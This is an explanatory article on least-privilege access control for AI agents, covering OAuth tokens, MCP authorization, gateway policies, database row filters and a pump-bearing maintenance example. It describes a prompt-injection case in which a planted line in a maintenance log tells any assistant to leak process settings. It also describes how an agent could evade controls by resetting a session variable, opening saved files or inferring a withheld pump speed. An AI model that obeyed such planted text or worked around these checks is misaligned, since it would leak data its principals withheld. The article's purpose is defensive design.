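# Least privilege for AI agents: context-dependent permissions at the level of API calls

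## Least privilege and how AI agents get access to data

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a structured request to an outside system, such as a request to search a mailbox, read a table or post a comment, and it consists of a tool's name and arguments. It goes through the system's application programming interface (API), the set of operations other programs can use, and the model reads the result before choosing the next call. Least privilege is the principle that a program or user should have only the access its task requires. Agents usually have more access than this, because the credentials people give them allow many more API operations than any one task uses.

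A factory's maintenance engineers might use an agent to work out why machines are wearing. The agent needs to read vibration measurements, but not staff records or the company's proprietary process data. This rule is easy to state but much harder to turn into something a computer can check on every API call without breaking the agent's work.

### The principles of 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that a fault in a program with few privileges can do only limited damage, and that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check. They compared the principle to the military rule of need-to-know.

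A limit has no effect unless the system enforces it, so they also asked for complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority. This includes accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also made them wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. They argued that the system should refuse access by default, because a mistake in a rule that permits access usually causes a wrongful refusal, which somebody soon complains about, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let people in and may go unnoticed.

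The 1975 paper also covers permissions that depend on circumstances, such as a file that opens only on weekdays between nine and four. Few systems at the time supported such permissions. The paper describes the worst complications as coming from permissions that change while programs run, especially when the programs themselves request the change, as AI agents routinely do.

### From a question to a row of data

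Suppose an engineer types: why has pump 7 been louder since Monday? The model receives the question together with a list of available tools. Many agents get that list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, as Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, recounts. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, a program called an MCP server lists each tool with a name, a description and a schema of its arguments. The model then produces something like this:

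```json
{
  "name": "read_vibration",
  "arguments": {
    "asset": "pump-07",
    "from": "2026-11-30",
    "to": "2026-12-04"
  }
}
```

This text is a proposal and carries no authority. The authority comes from the engineer, within the limits her employer sets. The MCP client, which is the software around the model, attaches it to the request separately, in a credential called an access token.

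Access tokens of this kind come from OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use another on somebody's behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that before OAuth, people gave outside applications their passwords. Each application then had all of the user's access until the password changed, and the user could not cut off one application without cutting off the others. OAuth has four parties. The resource owner, here the company or the engineer, can approve access. The client asks for that approval and takes proof of it to an authorization server, which issues the token. The client then presents the token to the resource server, which holds the data, validates the token and returns what the client asked for.

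A token represents a specific scope and lifetime. A scope is a named bundle of permissions, where a permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource. The provider's authorization server defines the scopes, and a client can only choose from its list. If the only scope for reading measurements covers the whole plant, the client cannot use scopes to confine the agent to pump 7. The footprint of a grant, meaning all the operations it allows, needed or not, therefore depends heavily on how the provider defined its scopes. Jones and Hardt (2012), in the part of the OAuth standard that covers ordinary "bearer" tokens, specify that any party holding such a token can use it.

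The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also uses OAuth, though its *Authorization* (2026) specification makes authorization optional. When developers implement it over the web, the MCP server acts as OAuth's resource server, and the client must send the token with every request. The server must confirm that the token was issued for it. It returns one error code for an invalid or expired token and another for a valid token with insufficient scope. It may not pass the engineer's token on to other systems, so an MCP server needs a second credential to access a measurement database. If that credential opens every table, the engineer's limits apply only as far as the MCP server enforces them. Microsoft's guidance from July 2026 therefore advises downstream services to check roles and scopes again on each call rather than rely on an upstream check.

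*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs from the human user to the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool. In this account, legitimate authority starts with the human and should only get narrower as it passes down the chain, and the model's output is only an input to the decision about access.

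### Who may read what

Somebody still has to write down what the engineer may read, and there are several established ways to do it.

Role-based access control assigns permissions by job. For example, everyone with the role "maintenance engineer" may read vibration data from every machine in the plant. Such rules are easy to write and audit, but an engineer has the same access whether investigating pump 7 or off duty.

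Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request by evaluating facts about it. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) list attributes of the subject, the object and the requested operation and, in some cases, conditions in the environment. A factory rule might permit a read if the engineer and the machine belong to the same site, the data is labelled "condition monitoring", and the engineer is on shift. This comes much closer to a permission that depends on context, meaning the facts that may affect a decision. However, somebody must label the data and keep the shift roster correct, since a rule about labels gives wrong answers on mislabelled tables.

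The third way, access by relationship, grants rights based on the links between people and things. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google system of the same name that stores facts of the form "user U has relation R to object O" and lets applications derive further rights from them. In the factory, an engineer assigned to line 3 could read data from pump 7 because pump 7 is part of line 3. When her supervisor moves her to line 5, her access changes too, provided someone updates the assignment.

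Real systems combine these methods, but none of them, in its basic form, bases access on the task, so the engineer may be allowed to read data from forty machines when her question concerns only one.

### Five levels at which to narrow an agent's access

A policy is a set of explicit rules stating which calls are allowed or forbidden, and under what conditions. An enforcement point is the component outside the model that checks each call against the policy and allows or refuses it. For an agent, such rules can apply at five levels.

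The first level is which tools the model sees. An MCP server can limit its list to the tools permitted by the scopes on the presented token, so an agent with a token for measurements need not see a staff directory tool. However, the list must not change as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection, so it is poorly suited to rules that depend on what the agent has already read. A client can also still call a hidden tool by name.

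So the server also has to check which call the client makes. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to implement proper access controls but leaves their developers to decide what is proper.

The third level is the arguments. Reading vibration data from pump 7 and reading it from every pump since 2019 are calls to the same tool with different argument values. The Model Context Protocol lets a server work out the required scopes from a request's arguments and context. A developer can also choose arguments to be copied into the headers of the web request, where a proxy can act on them without parsing the rest. Both methods work for an argument such as a machine number, but much less well for a database query written as free text, because the checker would have to understand the query. The specification includes a tool that accepts such queries among its examples.

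Fourth, the server can limit which data comes back. A log entry for pump 7 may hold the reading, the name of the technician who took it and the machine's settings. An MCP tool can declare a schema for its results, and structured results have to match it. A strict schema that allows only times, frequencies and amplitudes has no field for the name. These limits matter most when the underlying API can only return whole records.

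The last level is the set of permissions an agent passes to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the job. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a retrieval agent told to summarise, which should not inherit write access. One remedy is a token to which each holder can add restrictions, such as a task number, an expiry time or a limit on uses, before passing it on. These restrictions have no effect unless the receiving service can interpret them.

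### Why agents strain the principle

An ordinary program has a fixed function. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) compares agents with apps on an Android phone. An app's developer picks its permissions from a set list and presents them to the user at installation, and anybody with the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to inspect, because it starts with a sentence from the user and works out the program as it goes.

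Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, to report that the job is done. Least privilege here means that the agent can open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but can't access anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs the comment box. The system could wipe the agent's memory and derive a new policy, which is safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. It could instead adjust the old policy, but then it would be deciding on permissions while the agent's memory contains text from strangers. The researchers leave this as an open problem.

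Standard scopes offer little help with permissions this fine. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify a purpose, a set of relevant documents, a limit on the number of calls or an expiry when the task ends. Permissions also tend to pile up. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad reading role because that is quick, later wants it to fix the faults it finds, adds a writing role broader than the work requires, and never trims it. MCP can cause a smaller buildup within one session. When a call fails for lack of scope, the client requests the missing scopes along with all those it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing access it still needs, but the procedure has no step that removes scopes.

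### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Agents also read text that strangers wrote, which causes a problem with a precedent from well before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on the shared computers of a company called Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in that same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

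No check had failed, but the compiler ran with authority from both the company and the user, and the system could not mark which of them a given write relied on. Hardy considered the obvious patches. Confining output to the user's own directory would block legitimate uses, and protecting the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed. The rules for opening a file had meanwhile grown to need fourteen ANDs and ORs. He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and could give only capabilities he already held.

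Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that steers it away from its user's task. For example, someone could add a line to pump 7's maintenance log instructing any assistant that reads it to include the process settings for line 3 in its report. The agent has good reason to open the log. If its token also covers process data, the server receives a well-formed call with a valid credential and returns the settings. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a variant of Hardy's problem, in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions in untrusted content. An agent is an easier deputy to confuse than Hardy's compiler, which took only one file name from its user, because a sentence in a log can redirect everything the agent does next.

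Forbidding agents to follow anything they read would not work, because they learn to use a tool from its documentation, and an agent summarising one issue may rightly go on to a second issue that the first depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such cases from attacks by where the text came from and how much it changes the task, but they note that current agents have difficulty establishing where an instruction came from.

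### Why an instruction is not a permission

The easiest safeguard is to write "do not read staff records" into the prompt. A well-trained model will mostly comply, but the instruction is only one of the texts that influence its output, alongside the user's question and the contents of the log, and the token still gives access to the same data. Christodorescu and colleagues make the general point that a rule a model has learned holds with some probability, which varies with the input, and that nobody can prove it will always hold. In their example, a model correctly refuses 99 times in 100. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would get through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attackers can do better by searching for wordings that work.

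Instructions in a prompt are still worth writing. They help the agent avoid proposing calls that the server would refuse, and they can express preferences that no rule captures, such as limiting the detail about individuals in a report. But they cannot take an operation away from the agent. An enforcement point can, because it checks the call against the policy, and the planted sentence doesn't affect that check. The protection still depends on the policy. If the policy lets this token read anything in the plant database, it also allows the injected request for line 3's process settings.

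## A maintenance agent that may read vibration data but not staff records

A maintenance engineer at a fictional plant wants an agent to judge whether a bearing on pump P-101 will fail within 30 days. The plant keeps vibration streams from its pumps, an asset register that lists the bearings in each machine, work orders with technicians' names and free-text notes, production recipes, and shift rosters. The agent needs P-101's vibration data, the dimensions of its bearing and its repair history. It doesn't need the recipes, the rosters or the names of the technicians who did the repairs.

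*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, describes a similar task in a hypothetical case. An operator wants an AI system to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and hopes to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. The system needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and the operator has to protect the collected data and log any access to it. The case treats maintenance records as a single item, but in a plant like this one they describe people's work as well as the machine's history.

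### What industrial test agents can read

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed, publicly available description of the tools such an agent might have. In its simulated environment, agents work through 141 tasks about cooling equipment, using 2.3 million sensor readings from four chillers and two air-handling units. A supervising agent passes work to four specialist agents, which handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders. The tools can list the sites, the assets at a site and the sensors on an asset, and fetch an asset's past readings.

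The `history` tool, which returns past readings, takes a site, an asset, a start and an end, but not a sensor type. A gateway that checks arguments could therefore limit the agent to P-101 and to November, but not to vibration data. It would also have to filter the results to remove shaft speed readings.

An agent could also get around such a gateway by reading saved files. In a sample run, the sensor-data agent returned the path of a file containing the readings, and another tool, `jsonreader`, opens a file when given its name. If a plant copied this design with a shared folder, an agent without permission to fetch some readings could still open the file where another agent had saved them. This isn't a fault in the benchmark, which Patel and colleagues built to test whether agents can do the work, but a plant would need to put the saved files behind the same checks as the database.

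The benchmark's work orders come from IBM's maintenance software and cover 11 years. Technicians often wrote them up after the event, so the wording varies and the dates don't line up exactly with the sensor data. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) found that such records lacked failure labels and relied on free-text descriptions, often with jargon and gaps. The records also include estimated and actual labour hours. Their agent writes Python code and runs it on the records instead of choosing from a fixed set of tools. This makes it flexible, but a gateway can't judge a program from a few arguments, so the limits have to apply to whatever data the program can open.

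The chillers' sensors recorded a value every 15 minutes, which is often enough for temperatures but far too slow for a bearing, where a defect can cause 90 knocks a second. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (Chethan Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the benchmark, with a fifth specialist agent for vibration and tools that agents access through MCP. The paper's software can look up which asset identifiers, sensor tags and time ranges are available, and a permission for the bearing task has to specify much the same things.

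### Official advice for industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published voluntary principles for critical infrastructure owners who use AI with operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Several apply directly to what the maintenance agent should be able to read.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out, or passes it through a broker, so that the AI system has no standing connection into the control network. They suggest exporting only the features or summaries the system needs. The predictive maintenance system in their example has read-only access. They also want operators to log its inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of ordinary machines and users, and to track outgoing data by asset and identity.

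The principles call for protecting personal and proprietary information in industrial datasets, including ordinary process measurements. Temperatures, pressures and flow rates can reveal what an organisation is doing, and a model trained on them may keep them for longer than the plant would. CISA and its partners also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments. The agent should therefore report its judgement about the bearing to the engineer, who decides whether to stop the pump.

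The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by six agencies from five countries on 1 May, deals specifically with agents and puts privilege first among its five groups of risks. When announcing the guidance, CISA (2026) named privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than it should have. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary (2026) recommends introducing agents in stages, limiting them to low-risk tasks and enforcing strict privilege controls. The agencies also advise against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

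This advice covers the overall design, but the plant still has to work out individual permissions, such as whether its agent may read the notes field of a work order.

### An identity and a token for one task

The plant starts by giving the agent its own identity, `maint-agent-02`, instead of letting it log in as the engineer. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* lists distinct identities for agents among the May 2026 recommendations. The logs then show which records the engineer read and which the agent read for her. The plant can also set a ceiling on the agent's access. The engineer may close work orders and look at the roster, but the agent may do neither, whoever it is working for. A call goes through only if the engineer's permissions, the agent's ceiling and the grant for this task all allow it.

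The grant for the task needs more detail than an OAuth scope can usually express. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define an extension, also known as RFC 9396, that lets a client describe the access it wants in structured objects. For the bearing task, the client could send this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "https://plant.example/sensor-data",
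      "locations": ["https://gateway.plant.example"],
      "actions": ["read"],
      "datatypes": ["vibration"],
      "identifier": "P-101",
      "data_from": "2026-11-04",
      "data_to": "2026-12-04"
    },
    {
      "type": "https://plant.example/maintenance-history",
      "locations": ["https://gateway.plant.example"],
      "actions": ["read"],
      "datatypes": ["work_orders", "bearing_dimensions"],
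      "identifier": "P-101",
      "data_from": "2023-12-04",
      "data_to": "2026-12-04"
    }
  ]
}
```

The standard requires only the `type` field. It also defines `locations`, `actions`, `datatypes` and `identifier` as common fields, and the plant has added the two dates. These dates limit which data the agent can read. The token expires 30 minutes after issue, which limits how long anybody can use it. Without the dates, the agent could copy ten years of readings before the token expired.

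Once the engineer has approved the request, the authorization server can put the approved details inside the token or supply them when the gateway queries it. The server must refuse any request that contains an unknown type or field. Otherwise, if a client misspelled `data_from`, the server might ignore the unknown field and issue a token with no start date. The plant should also make both dates mandatory.

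Within one object, every action applies to every data type at every location. Suppose the engineer wants the agent to comment on work orders, and the developer adds "comment" to the actions in the second object. The token would then also allow comments on the bearing register. To avoid this, the client has to send a separate object for commenting on work orders.

The engineer may not know the pump's number when she makes the request. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe a client that requests access to a medical record without knowing its number, and the user then picks the record on the approval screen. The plant could let the engineer pick the pump the same way, so that the model doesn't choose which machine the token covers. Other parts of the request come from the engineer's question. Zhou and Patel already require each question to their agent to name an asset, an intended action and a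 time frame, which is most of what the two objects above contain.

The extension leaves the meaning of each type to the organisation that defines it. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that clients have no standard way to discover how to fill in a type and so rely on separate agreements. The draft would let servers publish a description of each type. Another draft, *AuthZEN RAR Profile* (2024), defines a stricter common format with separate entries for the subject and the resource, so the token would more closely match the form of the access rule. For now, a plant that buys agents from three suppliers would have to explain its sensor-data type to each of them.

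### The check at the gateway

Every call from the agent goes to a gateway, which is the enforcement point. The plant's policy is an attribute rule, and for this agent it could look like this:

```text
permit if
  subject   the agent is maint-agent-02, acting for an
            engineer assigned to the asset
  action    read
  resource  the asset, data type and dates fall within
            the token, and the data has an approved label
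  context   the token is valid and the task is still open
otherwise refuse
```

The gateway first validates the token. It then uses the tool's name and arguments to determine which action the agent has requested and on which data. It looks up the remaining facts, such as the engineer's assignment and the label on the data, in the plant's own systems. The gateway doesn't accept these facts from the agent, because text in a work order might cause the agent to supply false ones. If the rule permits the call, the gateway fetches the data with its own credential, filters it and logs the decision.

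Access depends on the task being open. If the engineer closes the task after ten minutes, the agent's next call fails, even though the token has twenty minutes left. The gateway therefore has to check the task's status on every call, and the agent can't work when the task system is down.

A simpler rule based on the user's role would be easier to maintain. *Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) proposes one for industrial agents, with a gateway that authenticates each user in two steps and checks each request against the user's role. Each user has exactly one role, so to confine an agent to P-101 for one afternoon, an administrator would have to create a role for that pump and that afternoon, and the engineer would lose her normal role while she held the new one. Ganie also expects the design to reduce prompt injection by keeping unauthorised people away from the agent. That would stop a stranger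 from typing instructions to it, but the agent would still read an instruction hidden in an old work order when an authorised engineer asked about the pump.

### Filters in the database and on the plant network

The gateway might contain a mistake, so the plant also limits what the gateway itself can read. In the work-order database, a row filter limits which records a query returns and column permissions limit which fields it can use. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the rules could be:

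```sql
ALTER TABLE work_orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY task_asset ON work_orders
  FOR SELECT TO maintenance_agent
  USING (asset_id = current_setting('task.asset')
    AND closed_on >= current_setting('task.since')::date);

GRANT SELECT (order_id, asset_id, closed_on, failure_code)
  ON work_orders TO maintenance_agent;
```

Before each query, the gateway sets `task.asset` and `task.since` to the values in the token. The database then returns only work orders for P-101 from the last three years, even if the query doesn't set those limits. The list of permitted columns excludes the technician's name, the labour hours and the free-text notes. Even without names, anybody who has both the labour hours and the roster could see how long a particular person took.

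A query that requests every column would fail under these rules, and the agent might then give up or try many variations. The plant could instead use a column mask, which lets the query succeed but returns a blank or a placeholder in the forbidden fields.

An agent that writes its own queries could get around these rules, because any PostgreSQL session can change a custom setting such as `task.asset`. If the gateway passed the agent's SQL straight to the database, the agent could set the value to P-102 and read that pump's work orders. The gateway therefore has to build the queries itself from checked arguments. For an agent that writes code, like Zhou and Patel's, the gateway could copy the permitted rows into a temporary dataset and run the code there, with no connection to the original table.

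Live measurements often travel over MQTT, a protocol in which sensors publish messages under named topics, such as `plant/line2/P-101/vibration`, and a central broker forwards them to subscribers. Most brokers let an administrator list the topics each client may read. The administrator should permit only the vibration topic, because the subscription `plant/line2/P-101/#` covers every topic below the pump's name, including its speed. This works if each sensor publishes separately. If one device sends vibration, speed and temperature in the same message, a topic rule lets all three through, and someone has to add a program that splits the message. The broker keeps at most the latest message on each topic, so the limit on past data has to apply in the database that stores the readings.

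OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data with industrial equipment, allows finer control. It represents the plant as a network of nodes, such as a pump, a sensor on the pump or a method that starts it. For each node, a server can give a role separate permissions to see that the node exists, read its current value, read its history, write to it or call it. The permission to see a node matters because the names in a recipe folder may reveal what the plant is making, even to a client that can't open the recipes. But an administrator usually sets up these roles for long-term use and won't change them for each question about a bearing.

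If the plant follows CISA's advice, the agent never connects to the MQTT broker or the OPC UA server. A collection program inside the control network reads the permitted sensors and pushes their data out to the database behind the gateway. The topic and node permissions then apply to the collection program. They can't vary by task, but a faulty gateway can't leak recipes that the program never copied.

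### A narrower token for a sub-agent

The agent might ask a sub-agent to go through the pump's work orders while it analyses the vibration data. The sub-agent doesn't need that data, and work orders from the past year may be enough. OAuth has a procedure for this called token exchange. The client sends the first token to the authorization server and asks for a new one for the sub-agent. The server can issue a token that covers only work orders from the past year and expires after ten minutes.

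Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, note that token exchange can represent either delegation or impersonation. The plant should choose delegation, because the new token then names both the engineer and the sub-agent acting for her. Under impersonation, the sub-agent appears to be the engineer, so the logs no longer show whether a person or an agent acted, even though the plant gave the agent its own identity to make that distinction.

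The server has to make sure that the new token is narrower than the old one. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two requests, because each type defines its own fields, and they warn against simply comparing the objects. For one type, permission to write may include permission to read, so a token with "read" would be narrower even if the word never appeared in the first token. For the plant's types, the server can check that the asset is the same, that the new actions and data types all appear in the old token, and that the new dates fall within the old ones. If the plant later added a field listing excluded columns, the server would have to check that the new list includes every column in the old one, because a shorter list of exclusions means more access.

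Two narrow grants can also do harm when the same agent holds both. Zhu and Wang give the example of a policy that lets an agent read sensitive data or publish material externally, but not both. Checking each permission separately would miss a violation, because each is allowed on its own. At the plant, the agent that reads the work orders should not also be able to email the bearing's supplier, and the authorization server can enforce this only if it tracks every grant an agent holds.

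The client software has to deliver the new token. In one AssetOpsBench design, the supervising agent calls specialists as tools and gives each one its instructions as a single piece of text. That text should never contain the token, because the model would then handle a working credential and could repeat it in an answer or a log.

### Five sample calls

With the rules in place, suppose the agent makes these five calls on the afternoon of 4 December:

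| Call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read vibration from P-101, 20 November to 4 December | Allow | The asset, data type and dates all fall within the token. |
| Read vibration from P-102, same dates | Refuse | The token covers only P-101. |
| Read work orders for P-101 since January 2024 | Allow in part | The token covers them, but the database leaves out names, labour hours and notes. |
| Read the shift roster for 28 November | Refuse | The token doesn't include rosters, and the agent's ceiling excludes them for every task. |
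| Read the shaft speed of P-101, 20 November to 4 December | Refuse | The plant labels speed as process data, and the token covers only vibration. |

The refused calls can all occur without an attack. P-102 is the same model as P-101 and runs on the same line, so comparing the two is a sensible way to tell a worn bearing from a change in the product. The noise started on the night of 28 November, so the agent might request the roster to check whether anyone worked on the pump. The engineer can approve a new token that includes P-102, and she can look at the roster herself. But each refusal interrupts her, and if it happens often, she'll be tempted to approve every pump on the line in advance.

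The refusal of the shaft speed causes more trouble, because the agent can't reliably diagnose the bearing without using it in some form.

### Wrong labels and names in the notes

The verdicts in the table depend on the plant's records being correct. Suppose an electrician connected a speed sensor to a channel that the register still lists as P-101's second vibration sensor. A request for vibration data now also returns speed data. The gateway has applied the rule correctly, and the log shows an ordinary permitted read. The plant can catch some of these errors by checking the data against the label. A vibration signal swings rapidly around zero, while a speed channel might stay near 1,500 turns a minute for hours.

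The opposite mistake, withholding data the agent needs, is less embarrassing but can do more harm to the pump. If nobody has labelled the sensor next to the failing bearing, the gateway withholds its data by default. The agent may then find nothing wrong in the data from the pump's other end and report that the bearing is healthy. The gateway should return a notice that it has withheld a channel, so that the agent can tell the engineer some evidence is missing.

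Inconsistent names cause similar problems. The same pump may be "P-101" in the register, "P101" in the measurement database and "PMP-0101" in the work-order system. RFC 9396 requires text values to be compared exactly, so a token for "P-101" doesn't match "P101" unless the plant has a table that links the names. Naming also varies in AssetOpsBench, where some questions refer to "Chiller 9" and others to an asset called "CU02004".

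A language model could suggest labels for a person to approve before the gateway uses them. In AssetOpsBench, one of the specialist agents already uses a model to match types of failure with relevant sensors. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, since an engineer can question the result. But if the gateway relied on the same matches to grant access, a model's guess would determine what the agent could read.

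Free-text notes are harder to deal with than labels. A technician might have written, "Replaced drive-end bearing. Jonas used the wrong grease again." The column permissions hide the field containing the technician's name, but not a name inside the note. "Again" is a comment on Jonas's work, but "wrong grease" may be the best clue in the database about why the bearing is wearing.

The plant could withhold all the notes, which is safe but loses the clue. It could instead use software to remove names, but the software may miss nicknames and initials or remove words the agent needs. For example, it might mistake "Woodruff" for a surname in "Woodruff key", a small piece of metal that fixes a part to a shaft. Even if the software removes every name correctly, the note's date and the roster may be enough to identify Jonas.

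To make analysis easier, Zhou and Patel used language models and an international standard to create 137 failure and maintenance codes, then labelled the work orders with them. As another option, the plant could label its work orders in a similar way in advance and give the agent only the codes, which is why the database rules above include a column called `failure_code`. If the list has a code for lubrication faults, the agent still gets the clue about the grease, but not Jonas's name. The codes also offer some protection against prompt injection, because the labelling model can pass on only one of 137 fixed values. At worst, a planted sentence could make it pick the wrong one. The agent loses anything the list doesn't cover, such as a remark that the pump only makes a noise when the valve behind it is half shut.

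### When the diagnosis needs a secret

A rolling bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that stays still, and balls that roll between them. If the track on the outer ring, known as the outer race, has a small pit in it, each ball that rolls over the pit causes a knock. The number of knocks per second is

(n/2) × f × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

where n is the number of balls, f is the shaft speed in turns per second, d is the diameter of a ball, D is the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls, and φ is the angle at which the balls press against the rings. If the balls roll without slipping, they travel around the bearing at a little under half the speed of the shaft, or f/2 × (1 − (d/D) cos φ). Each of the n balls passes the pit once on every trip, which gives the formula.

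The bearing in P-101 has nine balls, with d/D = 0.2 and φ = 0, so the formula gives 4.5 × 0.8 × f = 3.6f, or 3.6 knocks per turn of the shaft. The pit causes vibration at 90 Hz when the shaft turns 25 times a second and at 72 Hz when it turns 20 times a second.

So the agent can't interpret a peak at 90 Hz unless it knows the pump's speed. For a pit on the inner ring, the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus, and this bearing would produce 5.4 knocks per turn. A peak at 90 Hz could therefore mean a damaged outer ring at 25 turns a second or a damaged inner ring at about 16.7. Knowing only that the pump runs at between 15 and 30 turns a second doesn't help much, because damage to the outer ring could then appear anywhere from 54 to 108 Hz.

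The plant has a reason to keep the pump's speed secret. The manufacturer publishes how much liquid the pump moves at each speed, so a record of the speed helps an outsider estimate the flow into the mixing line and see when each step of a recipe starts. CISA and its partners list flow rates among the measurements that can reveal a plant's activities, and they link protecting such data to intellectual property.

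The gateway can use the speed without passing it on. It reads the vibration signal and the speed sensor and works out the shaft's angle at each moment. It then resamples the vibration at equal steps of angle, for example 256 times per turn, instead of equal steps of time. When it calculates a spectrum from these samples, the horizontal axis shows multiples of the shaft speed. The pit now causes a peak at 3.6 whether the pump runs at 25 turns a second or at 20, because 90/25 and 72/20 are both 3.6. Without knowing the shaft speed, the agent can compare this with the value it calculates from the bearing's dimensions.

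This conversion protects the speed only if the plant also changes the token. The data type "vibration" has to become something like "vibration by shaft multiple", so that the gateway refuses the first of the five sample calls. Raw vibration can reveal the speed on its own, and an agent with both versions could find the same peak at 90 Hz in the raw data and at 3.6 in the converted data, then divide to get 25 turns a second. The gateway must not reveal both the length of a recording and the number of turns in it, since together they give the speed. It should also remove electrical hum, whose position on the new scale reveals the speed. Hum at 50 Hz would appear at 2.0 when the pump runs at 25 turns a second and at 2.5 when it runs at 20.

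The conversion makes some diagnoses harder. Pipework resonances and motor faults linked to the electricity supply have frequencies that don't follow the shaft speed, so their peaks move or blur on the new scale. Analysts looking for bearing damage often start by isolating a band of high frequencies where the knocks make the metal ring. That band is fixed in hertz, so the gateway has to select it before converting the signal. Part of the diagnosis then happens in the gateway, and the plant has to trust and maintain much more code than a rule about asset numbers requires. The plant could run this code in the collection program, so that only the converted spectrum leaves the control network. That would fit the agencies' advice to move features or summaries out, but it would put more new software next to the controls.

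The agent also loses information about how serious the damage is. Vibration usually gets stronger as a pump speeds up, so a peak that doubles in a week may mean that the pit is growing or that the plant has switched to a faster recipe. The gateway could correct for this by comparing each reading only with earlier ones at a similar speed.

Even the 30-day limit depends on the speed, because wear builds up with each turn of the shaft. In 30 days the pump makes about 65 million turns at 25 turns a second and about 52 million at 20. If the agent estimates that the bearing will last another 58 million turns, the answer to the engineer's question is yes at the higher speed and no at the lower one. The gateway could compare the agent's estimate with the production plan and return only yes or no, but it would have to limit how many estimates the agent can submit. If the agent knew that the monthly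 total was below 100 million turns, it could use ten well-chosen estimates to work out the planned average speed to within about 0.04 turns a second.

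## Microsoft's and Google's permission tables, and whether a least grant exists

The plant defined its own data types, so it could write a token that covered only one pump and one month of readings. When an agent works with email, calendars or a cloud database, whoever grants the access has to choose from the provider's scopes. Under least privilege, they would choose the smallest grant that lets the agent finish its task, but the lists that Microsoft and Google publish don't always contain a smallest one.

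### How the two catalogues work

Microsoft Graph is the main API for data in Microsoft 365, including mail, files, chats and the staff directory. Microsoft calls its scopes "permissions". *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual naming pattern as a resource, an operation and an optional constraint. `User.Read` lets an app read the signed-in user's profile, while `User.Read.All` covers everyone in the organisation.

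In Microsoft Graph, a delegated permission lets an app act for a signed-in user and reach only what that user can. An application permission works without a signed-in user and can open the whole organisation's data, so an administrator usually has to approve it. The closest Graph comes to a token for a single resource is a narrower kind of permission for Teams, Microsoft's chat service, which confines an app to one team or one chat.

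Google publishes a list of scopes for each API method, which is a single operation such as fetching a message. Any one scope on the list is enough to call the method, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. Of the methods that need a scope, 46 percent accept more than one, and one accepts 73.

Sometimes every available permission is broader than an app needs. *OAuthHub* (2026), a study of how apps use Google data, gives the example of Canvas, a teaching platform that requests full access to a user's Google Drive. In the traffic the researchers observed, Canvas only read files, so that students could pick one to hand in. *OAuthHub* attributes such cases to scopes that cover more data than an app needs, although the researchers could not observe what the companies' own servers did with the access.

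### Two minimal grants for the same task

In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) gives "smallest" an exact meaning. Let M(s) be the set of operations that scope s authorises. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its footprint A(F) is everything those scopes allow between them:

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), over all s in F

A task T is also a set of operations. The grant is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F), meaning the agent can do everything the task requires. It is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside A(F).

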